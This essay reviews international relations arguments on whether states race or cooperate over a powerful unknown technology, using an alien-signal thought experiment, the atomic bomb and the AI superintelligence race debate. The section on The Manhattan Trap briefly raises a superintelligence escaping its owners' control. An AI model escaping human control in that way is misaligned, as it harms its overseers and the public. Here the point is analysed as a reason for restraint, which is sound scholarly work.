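# Whether states compete or cooperate over a powerful unknown technology, and what fiction adds to the analysis

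## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

When a new technology could change the balance of power between states, governments usually have to choose a policy before anyone understands it. They can try to keep the technology to themselves, race their rivals for it, or manage it jointly. Scholars of international relations disagree about which of these to expect, and they have only a handful of historical cases to argue from, chiefly the atomic bomb. Advanced artificial intelligence has made the question practical again.

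An invented case illustrates the choice. Suppose a radio telescope receives a signal from another star, and the people analysing it suspect that part of it is instructions for a machine. Nobody knows what the machine would do. The government of the country where the telescope stands learns of this a little before everyone else.

A government could keep the signal secret, though probably not for long. Garrett (2026), in *Beyond the Beacon*, points out that astronomers confirm a signal by giving other observatories the details they need to find it again, and that after an announcement any adequately equipped station can record it. *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (2022), one side of a published dispute over whether a state could monopolise contact, puts the cost of a suitable receiver at tens of thousands to millions of dollars. Realistically, a government can hide only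 its own progress in reading the message.

That leads to the second response, which is to race. A state lets the signal be public and puts enough cryptographers and computers on it to decode it and build the machine first. Garrett expects large companies to join in, since some have the computing power and AI systems for the job and no duty to disclose what they find. The race could last a long time. In *A Sign in Space*, an exercise with a simulated alien message, thousands of volunteers extracted the signal within days, but another year passed before anyone decoded the image it contained.

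The government could instead share the signal. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026), in its *Declaration of Principles* for searches of this kind, asks discoverers to report a confirmed detection openly to the public, scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations, to publish the data and any content, and to send no reply until international consultations have taken place. The declaration is voluntary, and no state is a party to it. States could go further and decide together whether anyone should build the machine. A government could also publish the signal while working to decode it in secret.

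### Four kinds of doubt

The machine in the signal is an extreme case of an unknown technology, meaning one whose power, dangers or feasibility are still in serious doubt when states must decide how to respond. A government can be nearly certain about one of these while guessing about the others. Officials have sometimes separated such questions deliberately, as in November 1941, when a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences (1941) listed the probability of success, the destructive effect and the time the work would take among the separate matters to consider urgently about a uranium bomb.

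The MAUD Committee (1941), a British scientific panel, began its study of the atomic bomb with "more skepticism than belief" that it would work. The members ended up convinced, but they warned that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, because nothing happens below a critical quantity of uranium. A government would therefore have to pay for much of the project before it found out whether the project was sound. The signal raises the same doubt in a worse form because, as Garrett notes, heavily compressed data can look just like noise, and an AI system trained on human languages may produce a fluent translation even when there is no message.

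A technology may work and still surprise everyone by what it can do. Britain's MAUD Committee estimated that its bomb would equal 1,800 tons of TNT. The first American test, Trinity, released the equivalent of about 20,000 tons in July 1945 (*Manhattan Project astrophysics*, Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). Trinity used plutonium and a different design, so the gap is not simply a calculation error. But a government that planned around the British figure would have prepared for a weapon less than a tenth as powerful as the one tested.

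Doubt about danger is uncertainty about the harm a technology might do to its owner and to bystanders. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might heat the air enough to set off a chain reaction in its nitrogen and ignite the atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke recount that his colleague Hans Bethe thought this very unlikely, but that the physicists could not rule it out because nobody had measured the relevant reaction rates. The United States tested a bomb anyway. The fullest written analysis, a report from Los Alamos National Laboratory, came a year after the test. It concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

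Finally, a government may not know how advanced its rivals are. In a study of its own record, the CIA recounts that American analysts gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, and repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union exploded one. Governments can also overestimate a rival's progress. German officials had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, but the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* describes how the scientists and leaders of the American project continued to fear a German one.

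### Why doubt about rivals matters so much

Scholars of international relations use the word anarchy to mean the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements, not chaos. A person who suspects a neighbour can call the police, but a government that signs a promise not to build the machine has no equivalent, so it has to consider what will happen if the other side breaks its word. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, adds that even sincere leaders cannot bind their successors.

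Anarchy produces the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Jervis uses the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended. Decoding the signal would create a similar problem, because a programme to find out whether the machine is a threat looks the same from outside as a programme to build it. The MAUD Committee reasoned this way about a weapon that did not yet exist, arguing that the work would not be wasted even if the war ended before the weapon was ready, since "no nation would care to risk being caught without" it.

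A government may also worry about relative gains, meaning what it gains compared with its rivals, rather than its absolute gains. Suppose two states decode the signal together, and one gains 10 and the other 15. Both are better off, but if the first fears that its partner will turn the extra 5 into weapons, it may prefer that neither gain anything.

### The same choice as two games

The tables below use game theory to show what each side wants. States A and B each decide whether to hold back or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, the second is B's, and higher is better.

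Stag hunt:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The name comes from a story in Rousseau about hunters who eat well if all of them keep their posts and trap a stag, but who lose it if one runs off after a rabbit. Each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to hold back, and competes only if it does not. The numbers are those of *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), an analysis of a race to superintelligence, meaning an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains; it uses the name "trust dilemma" for the game. (The table printed there makes sense only if one reads the column player's payoff first. Read in the usual order, it would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma.)

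Now change one payoff, the reward for racing while the other side holds back, from 2 to 12. The result is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (12 against 10) or races (1 against 0). B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, though each would have gotten 10 if both had held back. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* describes an equilibrium as an outcome in which each side is making its best response to the other. The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both sides race. The stag hunt has two, both racing and both holding back, so trust can affect which one the states reach.

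How much A must trust B before holding back makes sense depends on the payoffs. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, then in the stag hunt holding back is worth 10*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%, which is not a demanding level of trust. But this result depends heavily on the payoff of 0 that A receives if it holds back alone. If A expects to be conquered in that case, and the payoff is −50 instead, the game is still a stag hunt, but A must be about 86% sure of B for holding back to be the better choice. Jervis considers this fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma no value of *p* is high enough, because racing is worth 1 + 11*p*, which is always more than the 10*p* from holding back.

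A concern for relative gains can have the same effect without any change in the prize. If each state in the stag hunt cares only about its own payoff minus its rival's, mutual restraint is worth 0, racing alone is worth 2, joint racing is worth 0 and holding back alone is worth −2. Racing is then better whatever the other state does. A chance that the machine destroys its builders and their neighbours would have the opposite effect, because it lowers the payoffs whenever either state races.

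Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is also easier when the players meet repeatedly, because each can respond to the other's cheating in a later round. Jervis treats the indefinitely repeated version as similar to a stag hunt. It is doubtful whether repetition helps with an unknown technology, because there might be no second round if the first state to build the machine could dominate all the others.

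Officials sometimes reason this way. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson compared three outcomes. If Britain alone built, it would gain a defensive advantage; if Russia alone built, it would gain an offensive one; if both built, the advantages would cancel out, at some expense. He favoured building. Jervis remarks that Nicholson strongly biased the comparison by not mentioning a fourth outcome, in which neither side built.

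### Three schools

Realists hold that because states have no protector, they put survival first and judge rivals more by what they could do than by what they promise. Kenneth Waltz gave the theory its best-known modern form in 1979. Jervis starts from the same premise but shows that the pressure to compete is weaker where a state can survive being cheated.

Institutionalists, of whom Robert Keohane is the best known, accept that states are self-interested and that no higher authority governs them. They argue that states can still benefit from lasting agreements and shared organisations, which let each state see what the others are doing and give it more to lose by cheating.

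Constructivists think that anarchy alone does not determine whom a state fears or what it wants. In *Anarchy is what States Make of it* (1992), Alexander Wendt argued that power politics arises from states' dealings with one another rather than from anarchy itself.

### Kinds of invented case

The signal is a thought experiment. It keeps only a few features of a situation so that one can change a feature and work out what follows, and the two payoff tables do the same with numbers. A novel or film adds characters and a plot, and its author decides how the governments in it behave, perhaps because the story needs a crisis. In the film *Arrival* (2016), twelve alien ships come to Earth, and governments share what they learn at first but stop as mistrust grows. *When Aliens Land*, a chapter in a college textbook, uses the film to illustrate all three of realism, liberalism (the wider tradition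 that includes institutionalism) and constructivism.

A scenario is a written account of a possible future, meant to explore how events could unfold rather than predict them. Garrett describes scenarios about alien signals in which researchers combine a range of plausible detections with contrasting long-term backgrounds. In a simulation game, people or AI models play states or companies and make decisions under rules the designers choose. Nobody writes the ending beforehand, so the players can surprise the designers. *The Manhattan Trap* cites a war game of an AI race in which players who had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

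### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the prize is decisive, meaning that a lead would let its holder dominate all rivals. If the machine in the signal offers that, the reward for racing alone looks like 12, the penalty for holding back alone may be far below 0, and realists have good reason to expect a race. If the machine is more like a better power station, a state that gets it two years late loses only some money, so it can wait to see whether its partners keep an agreement.

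The danger may fall on everyone or only on the loser. If it would hurt both rivals, as an accident with the technology might, each government has a selfish reason to want nobody to build it, and institutionalists can argue for cooperation without relying on goodwill. Realists can reply that a government might accept a small chance of common disaster to avoid a larger chance of defeat.

A government that does not know what a technology does may hesitate to use it. It may also assume the worst about a rival's research and hurry, as the United States did when it feared an atomic bomb that Germany was not close to building. The response probably depends on which of the four doubts is greatest, since a government is more likely to be cautious when it is unsure of the danger and to hurry when it is unsure of its rivals.

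Constructivists differ most from the others over public mood. If newspapers and politicians describe the signal as a race, officials may leave joint restraint off their list of options, as Nicholson did. Describing it as a common danger may make restraint the first option anyone considers. A realist would expect such moods to fade once governments had worked out what a rival could do with the machine.

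## The case that states will compete for a monopoly

Realists who expect a race for an unknown technology do not have to assume that governments are greedy or that their leaders want war. They need only assume a cautious government, which might reason as follows:

1. A government cannot know what its rivals intend, and a rival that means no harm now may have different leaders in ten years.
2. It cannot rule out that the technology will give its owner a decisive advantage.
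3. If a rival gets that advantage first there may be no second chance, so waiting for better information could be fatal.
4. A prudent government therefore tries to get the technology first. It also tries to deny it to others, because a rival that caught up a year later would end the advantage.

The political scientist John Mearsheimer holds the strongest version of this view, offensive realism. *The Truth is Mostly Right Here* (Oxnevad, 2021) summarises it as the claim that each state would ideally become a hegemon, because that is the surest way to survive. Defensive realists, who follow Kenneth Waltz, think states want enough power to be secure, and that reaching for more can frighten other states into allying against them. A defensive realist could accept that the technology might be decisive and still advise against openly racing to get it.

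The argument holds even if the technology probably won't be decisive. Let *q* be the probability that it is decisive, *r* the probability that a rival gets it first if one's own state waits, *L* the loss from being dominated and *c* the cost of racing. If racing were sure to prevent domination, it would be worth the cost whenever *q* × *r* × *L* is greater than *c*. With *q* at 1% and *r* at 50%, the loss has to be more than 200 times the cost. A government that equates domination with the end of the state may well consider the loss that large.

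But the same calculation would justify racing for almost anything that someone could imagine being decisive. It also treats *r* as fixed, although the security dilemma implies that a state's own programme may make its rival hurry, and it omits any harm from racing itself. The argument for racing therefore depends largely on whether there is good reason to think that a particular technology would be decisive and that one state could keep it.

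### An alien signal as the prize

Wisian and Traphagan (2020) argued in *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* that merely detecting an alien signal creates "a measurable risk of conflict" between human states, because each may see a benefit in being the only one with access to it. Kenneth Wisian is a geophysicist and retired US Air Force major general, and John Traphagan is an anthropologist. They were more worried about people than about what the aliens might do, which until recently was the main concern in debate about the risks of searching for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI).

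Those who expect states to compete reason that any civilisation able to reach us would almost certainly be much older than ours, so knowledge that is trivial to the aliens might let one country dominate the world. They also think a country could physically control access to that knowledge. *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik* (Wisian, 2020) supposes that about a dozen facilities worldwide could send and receive interstellar messages, far fewer than the number of sites the United States and its allies decided to destroy in Iraq during the Gulf Wars. A superpower might therefore think it could protect its own access and cut off everybody else's. Wisian writes that the result could be the first world war fought purely for control of knowledge.

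VICE's *Scientists Are Gaming Out What Humanity Will Do If Aliens Make Contact* reports that the paper's historical cases run from the Peloponnesian War through the Renaissance to the Cold War. In his own summary, Wisian mentions the Byzantine Empire stealing the secret of silk from China, spies stealing nuclear secrets in the 1940s and 1950s, and the Great Game, the nineteenth-century contest between the British and Russian empires in Asia. He takes these to show that international law often does little to restrain states when they think something vital is at stake, and governments would care even less about a protocol written by scientists.

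Wisian and Traphagan recommended that SETI researchers build links with local police, secure the perimeters of their facilities, and arrange protection for themselves and their families. They suggested nuclear power plants, biowarfare laboratories and abortion clinics as models. Wisian also proposed binding treaties, which he called a long shot, and observatories run jointly by several countries, with data feeds that no member could interrupt. These last ideas are close to what his critics later recommended.

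### Whether anyone could own a signal

The critics were Jason Wright, an astronomer, Chelsea Haramia, a philosopher, and Gabriel Swiney, a lawyer and NASA policy adviser. In *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* they agreed that a struggle for control is possible, but thought the scenario too narrow to plan around. The signal would have to come from one of the nearest stars and be an intelligible message full of information. It would have to be strong enough to carry that information, yet too weak for any but the largest telescopes to receive. A few exchanges would have to reveal new physics that was powerful enough to dominate the world but simple enough for humans to use quickly. They listed nine conditions in all. If each had an independent, even chance of holding, all nine would hold in about one contact in 500. This is only an illustration, since the real odds are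 unknown and the conditions are surely not independent.

The dispute over physical control is partly about engineering. A search telescope is expensive because it has to point almost anywhere and cover a huge range of frequencies. Once someone has found the signal, a receiver needs to cover only one direction and one narrow band, so Wright, Haramia and Swiney think one could be built for a modest sum. Operators could also combine ordinary satellite dishes to match the sensitivity of a very large telescope, and this would look like normal satellite communication to outsiders.

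In Axe (2022), *Will First Contact With ET Spark a War Among Humans?*, Wisian replies that detecting a faint signal would still require something like a major radio telescope, and that these are few, slow to build and fixed in place. He is right that faintness matters, but neither he nor Traphagan has worked out how many signals only the largest telescope could detect, a gap they acknowledge in Cooper and Donlin (2022), *Would Global Conflict Follow First Contact?* Without that number, it is hard to say whether a temporary monopoly is a serious prospect.

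Distance also works against a monopoly. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about four light years away, so a reply to any question would take at least eight years. Most SETI targets are at least 200 light years away, so the wait would be at least four centuries. Rivals could build many telescopes in that time. Wright concedes that this argument does not apply to a one-way broadcast that already contains everything of value.

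Wright, Haramia and Swiney also doubt that the knowledge would be much use at first. Medieval scholars could have done nothing with a textbook on nuclear weapons design, because they had neither the physics nor the industry. And if one country were advanced enough to use an alien insight quickly, others would probably be close behind. This seems right for most technologies. Wright and colleagues allow an exception for fields where humans are already near a breakthrough, such as fusion and advanced AI, which could give the recipient "profound and lasting advantages". A realist would care most about these cases.

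Their appeal to nuclear deterrence is weaker. They say that a state with an alien weapon would still face nuclear retaliation, so even a superior weapon would probably not upset the international system. But as an article in Anthropology News points out, such deterrence works only if no country has a technology capable of a decisive first strike. No one knows whether the message contains such a technology, so nuclear deterrence might not hold.

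### Whether the analogies hold

Wisian's silk and nuclear cases show that states will go to great lengths to get what a monopolist has. They support the other half of his argument less well, because in both cases the secret got out and the monopoly failed. Wright, Haramia and Swiney point out that spies obtained nuclear weapons technology within a few years, although it was closely guarded. A government could still start a war over a monopoly that would not last, but an adviser who knew this history would have reason to think the monopoly was not worth pursuing.

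The critics also think Wisian and Traphagan caricature realism by assuming that states seek power for its own sake. A government might prefer the "incalculable prestige" of announcing the greatest discovery of the age to keeping it secret. They point out that countries gave away vaccines and medical equipment for influence during the Covid-19 pandemic, and that the United States and China both belong to ITER, a fusion project whose members share the intellectual property it generates.

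Neither example is a very demanding test, because vaccines do not let one country conquer another and fusion power is a long way from deciding a war. ITER shows that rivals can share a valuable technology, as a realist would predict, but it does not show whether they would share one they thought decisive.

### Guards at the telescope

Wright and his colleagues objected most strongly to the security measures. Armed guards at an observatory would suggest to outsiders that it had found something, and could provoke the espionage they were meant to prevent. The guards would also protect very little, because "you can't guard the coordinates and frequency with guns," as Wright told Cooper and Donlin, once astronomers have shared both.

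Wisian thinks this exaggerates what he had in mind, and he told VICE that the rebuttal contained "straw man" arguments. He says that any large organisation should have a lockdown procedure and a contact in the local police. If that is all he means, the disagreement is small. Wright and his colleagues accept protection for the scientists themselves after a detection, partly because researchers in other fields have already faced harassment. The danger comes from a visible change at one site, so a few routine precautions adopted at every observatory long before any detection would probably alarm nobody.

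False alarms offer some evidence about secrecy. In 2020 the press published the coordinates and frequency of a possible signal from Proxima Centauri before astronomers had confirmed it. The signal turned out to be interference. A claimed detection by FAST, China's giant radio telescope, became public in 2022 and quickly proved false. Astronomers at Berkeley had been involved throughout. Wright cites both cases as evidence that a detection would be hard to keep secret. They show that civilian astronomers are bad at keeping this kind of secret, but no government was trying to make them keep it. Michael Michaud, a former US diplomat who helped draft the first SETI protocol, told Cooper and Donlin that a military or intelligence agency might withhold a detection, either because it did not know what to do with it or because announcing it would reveal what its equipment could do.

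Wisian and Traphagan's case still has some force, though it is narrower than the one they published. A lasting monopoly on an ordinary radio signal looks very unlikely, but a short one is possible if the signal is faint or a secret programme finds it. Both sides agree that an alien probe inside the Solar System could set off a dangerous race, because a probe is a single object that one state could seize and remove.

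The most important surviving point is Wisian's claim that the perception of a valuable signal would drive events and that "the actual facts are almost irrelevant". His critics agree that leaders might wrongly believe a monopoly is possible and act on that belief. They think the remedy is open data and better-informed officials, whereas Wisian and Traphagan doubt that governments would listen. Both sides favour sharing the data, though, and here the critics have the better plan, because secrecy would encourage the belief that worries both sides.

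### Arming against something nobody has seen

Oxnevad takes the role of belief further. In an ordinary security dilemma, states have some idea of how large a force they need, because spies, diplomats and historians can estimate what a rival has and wants. States have no such information about an unconfirmed alien threat. With no language to learn and no history to study, analysts could only imagine what humans would do in the aliens' place, an error that intelligence analysts call mirroring. Because the threat has no known size, states can use it to justify almost unlimited arming.

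He adds that every state can use the threat as an excuse. A government can build new weapons and tell its neighbours, with some plausibility, that they are for use against the threat. It can also attribute sightings of its own secret aircraft to an unknown cause. He notes that a 2021 US intelligence report on unidentified objects listed classified American programmes, foreign systems and an unexplained "other" category as possible explanations. He thinks states could use these excuses until someone openly confirmed the threat.

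The first half of this argument seems stronger to me than the second. A weapon that could hit an alien ship could presumably hit a satellite, and on Mearsheimer's premises a rival should judge the weapon by what it can do rather than by its stated purpose. Oxnevad himself says that the idea of an alien threat worsens the existing security dilemma, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it reassures anyone. He also doesn't show a state arming mainly because of aliens. Shortly after the United States created its Space Force, the Pentagon described threats from Russia and China, which are enough to explain the policy.

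His reasoning does show what the realist argument implies without a limit on *L*. He holds that because a hostile encounter could mean extinction, the only safe course is to maximise military power in space. If the possible loss is infinite, any probability above zero justifies any expense. But by that reasoning, a government should spend without limit against every conceivable catastrophe, including ones that more weapons would make more likely, and no government could do that.

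### The same argument about AI

The engineering objections to a monopoly on alien contact do not automatically apply to AI. A radio signal reaches half the planet at once, but an AI model runs on particular machines, and its owner can try to restrict access to them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research and compress perhaps a decade of progress into a year or less. A lead of a few months might then become one of a technological generation. He compared the possible result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a better-equipped coalition defeated Iraq's army in about 100 hours of ground fighting. He also thought superintelligence might let its owner disable a rival's nuclear forces.

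Aschenbrenner concluded that the United States and its allies must build superintelligence before China and must protect their laboratories from espionage. He took the dangers of AI seriously, and he wanted a comfortable lead partly because it would let the leader slow down and make its systems safe. He thought a treaty would be unstable while the race was close, because each side would be tempted to break it and would fear that the other was about to. Once clearly ahead, the United States could offer others a share of the benefits in return for restraint.

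Later writers dispute nearly every step. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a volume commissioned by the research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Most contributors take artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a system that can do a broad range of valuable tasks at least as well as people. The editors did not impose a definition, so some of the disagreement may be about different systems.

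Two of the contributors disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do and may miscalculate. She suggests that a faster race could be safer if it were also more transparent. Miles Brundage thinks the pace itself is the danger because it leads rivals to cut corners on safety and security, as he says companies already do. He forecast that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. Although Kreps and Aschenbrenner both favour speed, her argument gives little support to the kind of race he described, because it depends on transparency and a state racing for a monopoly has strong reasons to be secretive.

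James Fearon, another contributor to the Perry World House and RAND volume, disputes the idea of a decisive prize. To disarm a nuclear rival, a state would have to destroy nearly all of the rival's weapons at once, using a plan it could never test under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon concludes that even a state with huge economic and conventional advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed equal. He worries more that AGI would help small groups to make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or to carry out mass subversion.

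If Fearon is right, *L* is much smaller than Aschenbrenner supposes, at least for nuclear powers. But Karl Mueller argues in the same volume that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly expects its rival to gain a disarming first strike may attack while it still can, and Brundage gives a similar warning. Mueller says such an attack can be averted by making it unlikely to succeed, by threatening retaliation, or by offering reassurance, such as through transparency or shared technology. The first includes hardening and concealing AGI facilities, which would presumably arouse suspicion, as Wright feared guarded telescopes would. Retaliation is difficult because a victim may not know who was behind a cyberattack or an act of sabotage.

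### Whether the prize is decisive

In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether racing is in a state's own interest. They doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers, and they argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and makes safety research less likely to succeed. They think cooperation, perhaps combined with careful deterrence, would secure most of the benefits at much lower risk.

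In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from economic history that national power depends less on inventing an important technology than on spreading it through the whole economy, which usually takes decades. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes much of this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry, helped by a large supply of ordinary engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and parts of the semiconductor industry, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. But computers spread more widely through the American economy, and Japan did not overtake it.

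If AI follows this pattern, being first to build a powerful system gives a country a modest head start, but how well its firms, schools and public services learn to use AI matters more. A country would then lose less by being second and gain less from a monopoly.

Realists have several answers. Ding's cases concern economic leadership over decades, but one military application might decide a war without having to spread through an economy. A sufficiently capable AI might also handle much of its own adoption, replacing the engineers whose scarcity slowed earlier technologies, although factories would still take time to build and weapons time to test. And even if Ding is right, states could still compete by trying to spread AI at home and slow its spread abroad, as the United States has tried to do with export controls on advanced chips. That contest would be milder, however, because a rival's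 engineering schools are less frightening than a first strike.

The last realist reply is that racing can be worthwhile even if a decisive lead is unlikely. Suppose a government is 90% sure that AI will spread slowly and that no lead will be decisive. With *q* at 10% and *r* still at 50%, racing is worthwhile if the loss from domination is more than 20 times the cost of racing, a condition that is easily met. But a government that acts on a 10% chance of domination has to take equally seriously any 10% chance it sees that the technology would destroy whoever built it. Aschenbrenner would say that a large lead leaves time to deal with that danger. He may be right, but a race against a capable rival is likely to produce a small lead.

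## The case that self-interest leads rivals to hold back

A government that races because it fears the worst about its rivals has reason to fear the worst about the technology too. Some writers argue that this second fear is a reason for restraint. Others think rivals can offer each other something in return for restraint, or compel it. None of these arguments depends on the rivals liking or trusting one another.

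### A race that defeats its own purpose

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, the source of the stag hunt payoffs given earlier, to answer people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. They grant their opponents' two main assumptions: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, and that governments are rational, put survival first and understand what is at stake. They then work out how dangerous a race would be if both were true.

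According to this argument, a lead would be decisive only if capability jumped suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Superintelligence would also have to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. A rival that understood this would see the project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres or chip factories to stop it.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a state might race without its rival attacking, and argue that none supports racing. The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and there would be no need to beat it. The leader might try to keep the project secret, but construction, electricity use and researchers' activity would probably reveal it. Or the rival might not attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. If the rival can steal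 the research through espionage, the leader gets no lead, and if it can't, it has a stronger motive to attack.

A leading state that avoided war would still have to control what it had built. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate the chance that it would fail, but they point out that a system able to overwhelm the armed forces of great powers would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. The sudden jump that makes a lead decisive would also leave the least time to work out how to control the system. Finally, whoever commanded the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, so a country that raced to protect liberal democracy could lose it at home. This last danger would not deter every government, because a ruler who expected to command the system might see it as a benefit.

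If governments accept all this, each prefers mutual restraint to a race, which makes the contest a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman add that even far from perfect inspections could be good enough, because a race would be so much worse than restraint.

Katzke and Futerman's own example makes this look optimistic. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20% risk of China building it, which it considers just as bad. Katzke and Futerman accept that a realist would expect the United States to build. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. If it put the risk of losing control at 50%, being a little over 50% sure would be enough. The example leaves out war and the danger at home, which would also favour restraint. Still, how good inspections must be depends on how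 dangerous leaders think the technology is, and they have to judge the danger while it is still uncertain.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. Dismissing it could make a preventive war less likely, they note, but would also remove the main selfish reason for restraint.

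A shared danger can restrain only one side. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which the leader pauses for safety because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway. The laggard treats the pause as its chance to overtake, so it would need a reason other than the shared danger to stop.

### Knowledge in return for restraint

A state might hold back in exchange for knowledge from its rival. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary working paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) model two states trying to reach "transformative AI", a breakthrough that brings lasting benefit to the winner and lasting harm to the loser. Neither state knows how many discoveries it will take. In each period, each state decides whether to fund research, which may produce a useful discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both. The state that is ahead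 can share some of its knowledge with the other.

The bargain works like this:

1. The laggard stops its own research.
2. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it passes on an older one that it has already tested, so the gap between them stays the same.
3. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the deal ends for good and they go back to competing.

The leader is then certain to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gives up the chance to be first but gets a steady supply of useful technology without paying for the research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one of them is experimenting.

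When the stakes are high, a deal in which the leader shares with the laggard to keep it from racing may work only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A laggard close behind would rather try to overtake, and a leader far ahead has little reason to share with a rival that probably can't catch up. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, the deal holds when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one, the laggard races, and if it is three or more, the leader stops sharing.

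The width of this middle range depends on the rewards. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything. If they are worth too much, both sides want to keep researching and no gap allows a deal. Surprisingly, a bigger final prize can make a deal easier. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing to a quarter in the same example, the leader no longer feared the laggard enough to share anything, however small the gap.

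If the leader paid the laggard a single large sum in cash, the laggard could take the money and go on racing. With regular payments, the leader pulls further ahead each year, and eventually it can stop paying because the laggard is no longer a threat. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before that point, a leader that expects this will stop paying earlier still, and the deal can unravel from the end back to the beginning. Sharing knowledge instead avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to race again if the leader cheats.

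Stafford and Trager also tried versions in which one side could hide what it was doing. Secret research by the laggard ruins some bargains but not all. The laggard has to pay for that research and risks an accident that exposes it, so it may prefer to keep receiving the leader's discoveries for free. If the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, the leader can share on a fixed schedule instead. Such a deal can collapse through bad luck, because the laggard can't tell a leader that has discovered nothing new from one that is cheating.

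Their historical example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and several could build a bomb. The final text, which the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968, calls on all parties to share peaceful nuclear technology, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) both inspects members and gives them technical help. Some scholars deny that the treaty offered this help in exchange for giving up weapons. Some evidence also suggests that states receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, so the help may increase the danger it was supposed to reduce.

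The treaty is a better guide to bargains between strong and weaker states than to a bargain between great-power rivals. Some of the states that gave up the bomb were under a nuclear ally's protection, while the two superpowers kept racing each other. The model has a related limit because it ends when the leader wins, so nothing in it restrains what the leader does next. A laggard might accept that if defeat meant losing money and influence. If it expected to be conquered, it is hard to see what knowledge could persuade it to accept. The rivals must also have a fair idea of the gap between them, but the CIA's forecast of the first Soviet bomb was wrong by almost four years.

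### Agreements that expire

Governments may also refuse a bargain because they can't tell who will gain more from it. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos models an agreement whose division of gains is unknown at first but becomes clearer with experience. She proposes limiting how long the agreement lasts and planning to renegotiate it. For example, two states could agree to decode an alien signal together for five years. If one turned out to benefit much more, the other would have lost five years' worth of relative gains and could then ask for better terms. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and its members made it permanent in 1995.

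The method works less well when many things unrelated to the agreement are also changing. A state whose economy is growing for several other reasons will find it hard to tell what joint research has contributed.

Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, tested the idea on a random sample of agreements from all four major areas of international relations. As her theory predicts, states chose agreements of limited duration more often when uncertainty was greater and when they were more averse to risk, and less often when such agreements were burdensome. This is good evidence that governments design agreements with uncertainty in mind. It can't show how often uncertainty prevented an agreement, because the sample contains only agreements that states reached. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements*, likewise argue that states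 reopen investment treaties after learning what their commitments mean in practice.

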